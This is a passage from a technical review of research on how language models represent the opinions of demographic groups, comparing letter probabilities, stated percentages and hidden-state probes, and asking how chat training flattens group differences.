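| Soft accuracy, stated percentages | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.765 |

The stated percentages align better than the letters for every model, but they are hardly any better at identifying the most popular answer, with an average soft accuracy of 0.788 against 0.787 for the letters. The gain comes from the shape of the distribution. Across six models and three other sets of survey questions, average normalized entropy was 0.32 for the letters, 0.85 for the stated percentages and 0.75 for the real answers. The percentages were therefore somewhat too flat, but much closer to the real answers than the letters were.

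Part of the disagreement over the most likely answer may be less serious than it looks from the 37% figure, because the top two options in a flat distribution are often close together. In the example Liu and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the letter probabilities put 65% on family being "rather important", while the stated percentages are 40% for "very important" and 35% for "rather important". Moving three percentage points from "very important" to "rather important" in the stated figures would make the two agree on the most likely answer.

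The tasks in the prompts also differed. For the letters, the model had to give one answer for, say, "a typical respondent from Mongolia". If 60% of Mongolians choose an option, a typical respondent chooses it, and a model that encoded this could reasonably put nearly all its probability on that option. The concentrated distribution would be a good answer to the prompt but a poor estimate of public opinion.

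Liu and colleagues call the stated percentages the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities its behavior. But writing percentages is also behavior, and users may well ask for them. The labels fit best when a company wants to simulate individual respondents, because the answers the model gives matter more there than an estimate it could write.

For that purpose, they mix the two distributions:

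$$\hat p_{\text{mixed}} = w\,\hat p_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,\hat p_{\text{stated}}$$

They choose $w$ so that the mixture usually has the same top option as the letters. Across six models and three datasets, agreement with that option rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the average distance from the human answers grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture therefore predicts the model's answer better but is a slightly worse estimate of what people think.

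### Why Mongolia came second

A model can also get a high alignment score for a country without knowing anything about it. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The prompts for this ranking didn't name a country, and the researchers compared the same stated percentages with every country's answers, so the ranking can't reflect knowledge of any particular country.

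The model scored well on Mongolia because the country's answers and the model's percentages were both spread almost evenly over the options. An even split without any model scores nearly as high. The last column of the table shows how far the model got from the even split's score toward a perfect 1.

| Country | Stated percentages | Even split | Share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
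| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The raw scores for the United States and Mongolia are practically equal, but the model's percentages beat an even split by much more for the United States. Stated percentages therefore need the same kind of baseline as probes, and should beat both an even split and a guess that ignores the group.

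Mongolia dropped to tenth place for the same model in the ranking based on the mixed distribution. Liu and colleagues take this as a correction. They also compared the rankings with the models' scores on a quiz about everyday culture. In 10 of 12 tests, alignment scores based on the mixed distribution followed the quiz results more closely than those based on stated percentages. But the quiz covered only 11 of the countries, so this is modest support.

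### One letter and a written answer

Letter probabilities can also differ from what a model writes when it is free to answer in sentences. Suppose a chat model has a 90% chance of starting with "I", as in "I don't have personal opinions", and gives A, B and C only 6%, 3% and 1%. Rescaling the letters to total 100% gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The result looks like an opinion, although the model would rarely have picked any of the three. A real example is Hu and colleagues' steering experiment, where "subject" displaced the political answer.

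Instructions to reply with one character, such as those in *Speak vs. Know*, make this less likely. They also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have written. Meister and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, in which models expressed different opinions in open-ended text than in multiple-choice answers. They restricted their own benchmark to multiple choice because chat models often refuse to write at length about controversial topics, nobody knows exactly how real users would ask, and automatic grading of long answers has its own biases.

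The difference between a model's single choices and its stated distribution also appears outside politics. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had a model either name one travel destination, repeatedly, or write out probabilities for many destinations at once. The single choices covered very few places. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions was 0.61 to 0.64, where the maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely reduced the divergence.

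*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (2024), a review of this research, also warns that different evaluation methods can give different results. Readers comparing two studies have to check which output each one used.

### The comparison a probe still has to win

Researchers also use the words "probe" and "knowledge" differently, which adds to the confusion. Santurkar and colleagues describe reading the probabilities a model gives to answer letters as probing its opinions. Shen, Singh and colleagues, in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, use the term for three methods that involve no trained probe, including letting the model write text. Jahanparast and colleagues treat a model's knowledge of opinions as what a trained probe can read from its hidden states, while Liu and colleagues treat it as the percentages the model writes. The same three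 researchers had already used stated percentages to represent a model's opinions in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), because Meister and colleagues had found them more accurate than the alternatives.

Two papers can therefore both report that a model knows more than its answers show and mean different things. In *Speak vs. Know*, the model can express the knowledge in words. Jahanparast and colleagues found that the probe beat the next-token outputs, which leaves open whether the model could have written down the same distribution. That result would not yet meet Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge, which requires a probe to beat every external score.

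No published study appears to have compared a probe with stated percentages for the same groups and questions. In Meister and colleagues' benchmark, changing from letter probabilities to stated percentages cut the error by 36% for GPT-3.5, 51% for Llama-3-70B and 58% for GPT-4. Jahanparast and colleagues' probes cut it by 52 to 66%. These figures come from different models, questions and error measures, so either method could be more accurate. But the benchmark shows that a large improvement over letter probabilities is possible without access to the model's internals.

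A fair comparison would also require measuring more than total error. The table gives invented figures for the share who choose "a great deal" on the gun question. The letter probabilities come from the earlier two-number example.

| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Average error | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 43% | 15% | 0 points | 28 points |
| Letter probabilities | 88% | 86% | 58 points | 2 points |
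| Stated percentages | 58% | 31% | 15.5 points | 27 points |
| Probe | 33% | 24% | 9.5 points | 9 points |

The probe has the smallest error. The stated percentages are too high for both parties, but the difference between them is nearly as large as the actual difference. Subtracting 15.5 points from each would leave an error of half a point. The probe gets this kind of correction from its training on survey results, so the stated percentages should get it too. Researchers could fit a simple adjustment on the questions used to train the probe, then test both methods on new questions.

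The choice of model would also matter. Most opinion probes use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Meister and colleagues found that smaller models had trouble writing a series of answers in the required format. A model this small might state poor percentages because it can't handle the task rather than because it lacks information about the group. Chat training would help it follow the format but may also change its answers. Trying several prompts, some with real results from other questions, would show how much the format matters.

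The model could also repeat figures from its training text. Pew publishes its results as percentages by party, so that text may include phrases like "43% of Democrats". Questions from surveys published after the model's training would rule this out and would also make the test stricter for the probe.

If the stated percentages did as well as the probe, the model could voice at least as much as the probe finds. If the probe did clearly better, the result would be harder to interpret, because a different prompt might still get the model to state the information. Gekhman and colleagues' way of training suggests a further check, which is to train the probe only on groups and questions for which the model already states accurate percentages, and then test it where the stated percentages are wrong. Success there would be much stronger evidence that the model encodes a view it doesn't voice, because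 the probe would have learned to read opinions from cases where the model could also express them.

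## The same knowledge before and after chat training

A chat model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. If the chat model gives nearly the same answer for every group, this later training is an obvious possible cause, but probing the chat model alone can't confirm it. Researchers would also have to probe the base model and check how both models' answers vary by group.

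The table lists the main possible patterns. A probe succeeds here only if it predicts how groups differ on new questions, and answers count as varying only if they vary in the right direction.

| Probe on base model | Probe on chat model | Base answers vary | Chat answers vary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | No | No | The knowledge was never there |
| Succeeds | Fails | Yes | No | Chat training destroyed it |
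| Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes | No | Chat training stopped the model from showing it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No | No | Something older than chat training keeps it hidden |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No | Yes | Chat training brought it out |

The rows with a failed probe are the least certain, because chat training could keep the information but move it to another layer, or change its form so that a linear formula can't read it. Researchers should therefore fit a new probe to each model, at several layers. If a probe fitted to the base model also works on the chat model without refitting, chat training has left that part of the hidden states largely unchanged.

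### Flat answers without any loss

Chat training can flatten a model's answers even if it destroys nothing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, rewards answers that people tend to prefer and penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

$$P_{\text{chat}}(y\mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}P_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y'))}$$

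Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $\beta$ lets training pursue the reward further.

Suppose a base model gives the true shares for "a great deal" on Pew's gun question, 43% for Democrats and 15% for Republicans, and the reward then raises the log-odds of this answer by 6 for both parties. The chat model gives it a probability of 99.7% for Democrats and 98.6% for Republicans. The gap has shrunk from 28 points to about one, but the difference in log-odds is still 1.45. Subtracting 6 from both log-odds would restore the true shares.

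Real training may not follow this formula, because it changes weights that the model also uses for other purposes. We need experiments to find out whether training damages a model's knowledge of groups.

### Tuned models and their base versions

Santurkar and colleagues described the flattening in 2023 after comparing base models with versions trained on human feedback. To understand why text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option, they exaggerated each political group's real answers so that almost everyone in the group appeared to choose the group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

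Without an identity prompt, text-davinci-003 also matched the real answers of every ideological group less well than davinci, OpenAI's older base model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.661 for very conservative people, compared with 0.772 for davinci, and 0.721 for liberals, compared with 0.774. Identity prompts helped most models, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the differences between groups remained. OpenAI never released the weights of davinci or text-davinci-003, so outside researchers can't probe either model.

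Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how well the models adjust their predictions to new information in the prompt, such as when predicting a person's next survey answer from several of their others. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the tuned models had not become worse at learning from examples in general.

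After chat training, the models also matched distributions of answers less well in 20 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of international survey questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers rose from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama.

Much of this damage is reversible. Sorensen and colleagues retrained both the base and tuned models on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, including opinion data, and tested them on other datasets. Retraining lowered the average divergence from 0.083 to 0.069 for the base models and from 0.228 to 0.069 for the tuned ones.

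Suh and colleagues found something similar with Llama-2-7B-chat. Its average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.308, far worse than the base model's 0.173 and worse even than an equal split over the options. After training on SubPOP, the chat model reached 0.109 and the base model 0.106. The gap between the trained models was larger on questions from the General Social Survey, where the chat model scored 0.148 and the base model 0.121.

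Both starting points were retrained on the same data, so these near-ties suggest that chat training had removed little that was useful for the retraining. But both studies measure total error, so they don't show that the models' knowledge of differences between groups survived.

A chat model can also respond to a group label in the wrong way. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were, and compared their ratings with those of real demographic groups. The models included 11 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the tuned models, naming a group had little effect on average, because it moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The base models didn't show this asymmetry. Overconfidence can't fully explain the asymmetry, because it also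 appeared in a measure that uses only the most likely rating. The study covers judgments of texts rather than political opinions, but it shows that a small average effect can hide opposite effects on different groups.

### Unable or unwilling

Dierking and colleagues tested whether models that fail to take on a view are unable to identify the matching answer, or can identify it but don't give it. Each question describes an everyday decision with two possible actions, which represent opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favor one side, and tested them at many points during training. One prompt described a side and told the model to answer accordingly. Another gave the same description but only asked which answer expressed it.

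The models could follow either side at first. As training continued, they became harder to steer toward the side they were being trained against. Most of the failures to steer them were on questions where the model had also stopped identifying the right answer, and only a small share were on questions where it still could.

Two other results suggest that the knowledge was not lost. Further training on the identification task alone restored much of the ability to follow the opposing side, while the model's default preference mostly stayed the same. Some versions that no longer chose the opposing side's option could still argue for that side in their own words.

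The identification task also depends on the model's output. A model that strongly tends to choose one side's answer may do so even when the prompt asks for the other side's, although its hidden states still distinguish the two. To test this, researchers could train a probe on the original Llama-3.1 to predict which answer expresses the requested side, then refit it at later stages of training. If the probe still worked on new questions where the model's identification failed, the model would have kept the information and lost only the ability to report it.

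The experiment trains on one value at a time, whereas deployed chat models learn from many goals at once. It therefore shows what training on a single value can do, but not how much of this happens in ordinary chat training.

### Robbani's comparisons

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models for arguments that people with different demographic traits would make. On half of the 16 questions, the arguments supported the same view whatever the trait. The researchers attribute this to training on human feedback, but they tested no base model, so the arguments may have been just as uniform before that training.

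Robbani compared models at different stages of training. Besides Mistral-7B, he measured his map of groups in Qwen3-8B-Base and in two versions of it trained to simulate people. OSim-8B-Mid was trained on ten billion tokens of behavioral data, and OSim-8B also went through reinforcement learning. The table gives the held-out correlation between each model's map and the survey.

| Pair of traits | Qwen3-8B-Base | OSim-8B-Mid | OSim-8B |
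|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Religion and party | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Race and party | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The map and the accuracy of the models' answers barely changed. This shows that a model's arrangement of groups can stay nearly the same through a lot of further training. The result is much weaker evidence about chat training, which has a different purpose. Because accuracy changed so little, the experiment also produced no case in which a model kept its map but its answers stopped reflecting what it knew.

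Robbani reports only outputs for a chat model. Swapping the whole identity changed Mistral-7B-Instruct's predictions by 3.9% of their error, compared with 3.2% for the base model on the same questions.

These percentages are shares of each model's error, and the instruct model's error was nearly twice as large, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.66 compared with 0.37. The swap therefore moved the instruct model's predictions about twice as far, by about 0.026 compared with about 0.012 for the base model. The instruct model's small movements were also more often correct. In 64% of pairs, its prediction for a group was closer to that group's real answers than to the other group's. For the base model, the share ranged from 52% to 62%, depending on the traits.

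By this measure, chat training made Mistral's answers less accurate overall but slightly more responsive to identity. The base model's answers were already nearly flat, so chat training can't be the whole cause of the flatness in this model.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The instruct model received its prompts in a chat format, which may have helped it pick up the identity. Robbani also compared version 0.1 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model. He ran neither the map nor the probe on the instruct model, so the results can't show which row of the first table applies to Mistral.

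### Identities that converge in the upper layers

Information about identity could also weaken between a chat model's middle layers and its output. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models the profiles of 500 simulated respondents and one question from the World Values Survey. At each layer, they measured how far each respondent's final-token hidden state was from its nearest neighbors. The states were close together in the lower layers, spread out in the middle and close together again in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues call this "diversity collapse" and argue that it helps explain why simulated populations give such similar answers.

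The similar answers could equally explain the bunching. The upper layers prepare the next token, so the model's hidden states there should be similar for respondents who are about to receive the same answer. Some of the spread in the middle layers may come from differences in language, because the prompts in this comparison were in several languages.

Hidden states can also bunch together without losing information. If every difference between them shrinks to a tenth of its size, a probe with weights ten times as large makes the same predictions.

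Wang and colleagues countered the bunching by adding a vector for each demographic trait to the model's hidden states. They computed these vectors from its hidden states as it answered questions in different roles. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method, which also includes random noise and vectors for different languages, reduced the KL divergence from the human answers from 1.29 to 0.40. Removing the trait vectors raised it to 0.67, so they helped. Removing the noise raised it to 0.57. Since noise contains no knowledge of any group, part of the improvement came simply from making the answers more varied. The study includes no base models, so it can't establish whether chat training causes the bunching.

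### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained a probe on groups' survey answers in both a base model and the chat model made from it. Ball and colleagues used base and tuned pairs, but their probes learned parties' positions. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is closer in design, training linear probes to tell preferred from rejected responses in pretrained models and in versions optimized for human preferences. Accuracy depended mostly on the dataset, with about 75 to 80% on one and 58 to 62% on another. The pretrained models already contained information about which responses people prefer. These results concern human preferences in general, so they don't show whether knowledge of how groups differ survives chat training.

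Running opinion probes on a base model and its chat-trained version would fill part of this gap. Both models would receive the same plain-text prompts, and the chat model would also receive them in its usual format, to separate the effect of training from the effect of prompt format. Researchers would then score how well each probe predicts differences between groups on topics it wasn't trained on.

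Success with the probe on both models would show that the information survived chat training, but not why the chat model leaves it out of its answers. The reward may have pushed every group toward the same option, as in the gun example. Researchers could check this by fitting one constant per option and seeing whether the group differences return. The model may instead avoid generalizing about groups when it answers as one person, yet give reasonable figures when a prompt asks for percentages. Or the later layers may no longer use the information.

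To help locate the change, researchers could copy hidden states from a middle layer of the base model into the chat model and let the chat model finish the answer. If its answers then varied correctly by group, its later layers could still use the information, and the problem would lie in what its earlier layers pass on. If the answers still didn't vary by group, the later layers would be the likelier cause, provided that they can still process the base model's hidden states.
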